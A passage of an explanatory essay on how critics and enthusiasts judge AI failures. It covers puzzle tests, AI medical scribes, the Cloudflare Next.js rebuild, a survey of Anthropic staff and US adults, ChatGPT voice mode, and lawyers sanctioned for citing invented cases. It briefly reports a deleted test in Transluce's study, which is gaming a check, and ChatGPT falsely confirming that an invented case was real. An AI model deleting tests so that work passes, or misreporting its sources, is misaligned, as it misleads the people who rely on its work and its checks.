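The reply does become unfalsifiable if its supporters count every success as proof and blame every failure on the choice of model. They can avoid this by making specific predictions in advance. An advocate might name a current AI scribe and predict that it will make a serious error in fewer than five of 100 notes. If it makes serious errors in 12, she has to accept that she was wrong about that scribe and can't ask everyone to wait for the next version.

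Critics can make their claims unfalsifiable in the same way. Hutchins used to test models on an old puzzle about taking a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a small boat. Early models could solve it, but failed if he replaced the wolf with a lion. Later models handled such changes but failed on trick versions, such as one in which the boat has room for everything. Developers then fixed many of those failures too.

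Hutchins strongly suspects that they did this by adding parts built for particular problems, without giving the models any ability to reason. He gives no direct evidence. If each new puzzle a model solves counts only as another special fix, no puzzle can show that he is wrong. He could avoid this problem by writing new puzzles, keeping them private, and saying beforehand how many a model would have to solve to change his mind.

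### Enthusiasts overlook failures too

Ptacek's claim about hallucination holds only where software can detect the mistake. An invented function causes an error as soon as the program calls it, but an AI medical scribe can record a physical examination that never happened without triggering any error message. Ptacek restricted his essay to programming, but some readers repeat the claim about AI in general.

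Software also has failures that its automatic checks miss, such as the deleted test in Transluce's study. Bennett gives a larger example from Cloudflare, which provides security and other services for websites. It used AI to rebuild Next.js, a popular tool for making websites, and had agents review the code and respond to each other's comments. According to Bennett, the first public version couldn't run even the basic sample site and apparently had many security flaws.

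People who examined the project found that the developers had listed the features they wanted and copied only the original tests for those features. This left out some of the awkward tests that the makers of Next.js had added over the years, including one that checked whether a security feature failed safely. So the new version could look fully tested even though it hadn't been checked for known dangers.

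An enthusiast who had seen only the speed of the rebuild would have misjudged it as badly as a critic who had seen only the broken sample site. Enthusiasts and critics both make the mistake of ignoring evidence of failure, and the argument about critics contains no reason to think that critics make it more often.

### What Anthropic's staff and the public expect

A survey from October 2026 offers a rough test of whether outsiders misunderstand today's AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with adults in the United States. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary, 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees took part that August. They estimated when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery.

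The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. They differed much more about the future and about how much time AI saved them.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (people with jobs) | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% (people with jobs) | Over half |
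| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (people who use AI at work) | 59% |

If the public had badly underestimated current models, the two groups should have disagreed about the present too. The survey is therefore evidence against the broad version of the argument, that outsiders don't know what AI can do.

The survey is much weaker evidence about failures. Two people can agree that AI writes emails as well as a professional while having very different ideas of how often it gets a date wrong. Most US adults also aren't public critics, and the survey didn't compare anyone's answers with test results, so the groups could agree and both be mistaken.

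The method may also have made the agreement look closer than it was. The adults came from an opt-in online panel, which leaves out anyone who doesn't use the internet. Between 12% and 21% of the adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers excluded those answers. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

The last row of the table does show a current difference. It fits Karpathy's explanation, because Anthropic's staff have excellent tools and do a lot of technical work. But the figures are people's own estimates of the time they saved, and such estimates proved unreliable in METR's trial. The staff may gain more from AI, overestimate their gains, or both.

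The forecasts don't show that either group has overlooked anything. A person can know exactly how often today's models fail and still make a wrong forecast for 2030. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The researchers think the groups have similar theories of the economy and disagree because they have had different experiences of AI.

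### A voice assistant and the car wash

Karpathy mentioned viral videos in which ChatGPT's voice mode got simple questions wrong, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash (you have to drive, because the car needs to be there). Willison explained that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than the rest of ChatGPT. When asked, it gave April 2024 as the date its training data ended. Models can be wrong about this, but the date fitted the age of the model he thought it was using.

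All three premises hold for someone who shares the video as proof that AI can't answer a simple question. Practitioners knew that the voice mode was weak, its weakness bears directly on the claim, and the person sharing the video probably didn't know about it. The video can't support a conclusion about the best models available at the time.

But it is fair evidence against the voice mode. People who talk to ChatGPT get the model that OpenAI has chosen for that feature, however good its other models are. Willison thought many people wouldn't realise this, since they would assume that the AI they can talk to is the smartest one. OpenAI could have prevented much of the confusion by showing the model's name and age on the screen.

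### A headline about diagnosis

In the hypothetical study, a cheap model from early 2025 diagnosed 60% of 200 written cases correctly. A newspaper reports this in mid-2026 as "AI misses two in five diagnoses". Unlike the viral video, the study gives the total number of cases. The 95% interval runs from about 53% to 67%, so bad luck probably didn't affect the result much. But the headline presents one cheap model's result as if it applied to AI in general.

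The reporter overlooked evidence that bears on the headline. Company secrecy doesn't excuse this, because the paper names the model and explains that the doctors had switched off its reasoning mode, and anyone can look up which models have come out since.

Practitioners may not know the right figure, though. A hospital that has tested its own diagnostic tool knows how that tool does with its patients, but not how AI in general would do on these 200 cases. Practitioners can tell the reporter that the result is out of date, but until someone reruns the cases, nobody knows whether a current model would get 65% or 95% of them right. The headline is wrong about which systems the study tested, but it could be close or far off on how often today's systems fail.

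### Lawyers and invented cases

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real and believed its answer. Courts have since penalised many other lawyers for citing decisions invented by AI.

The claim that critics ignore the evidence fails in this case. Critics, like practitioners, know that language models can invent sources. The court's decision is public and names the false citations, so anyone can check that the cases don't exist. Critics who use the decision to warn lawyers about chatbots are right, and they didn't need a company's private tests to learn of the problem.

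Court records are weak evidence of how often language models invent cases, because they don't count the briefs lawyers wrote with AI in which every citation was real, or the false citations nobody noticed. A rising number of penalties could mean that models are inventing more cases, that more lawyers are using them, or that judges have become better at checking.

Practitioners might point out that software can look up every citation in a legal database before the lawyer files the brief, much as a coding agent can detect that a function doesn't exist. But the lookup wouldn't catch a brief that misdescribes a real decision, so the lawyer still has to read the decisions it cites.
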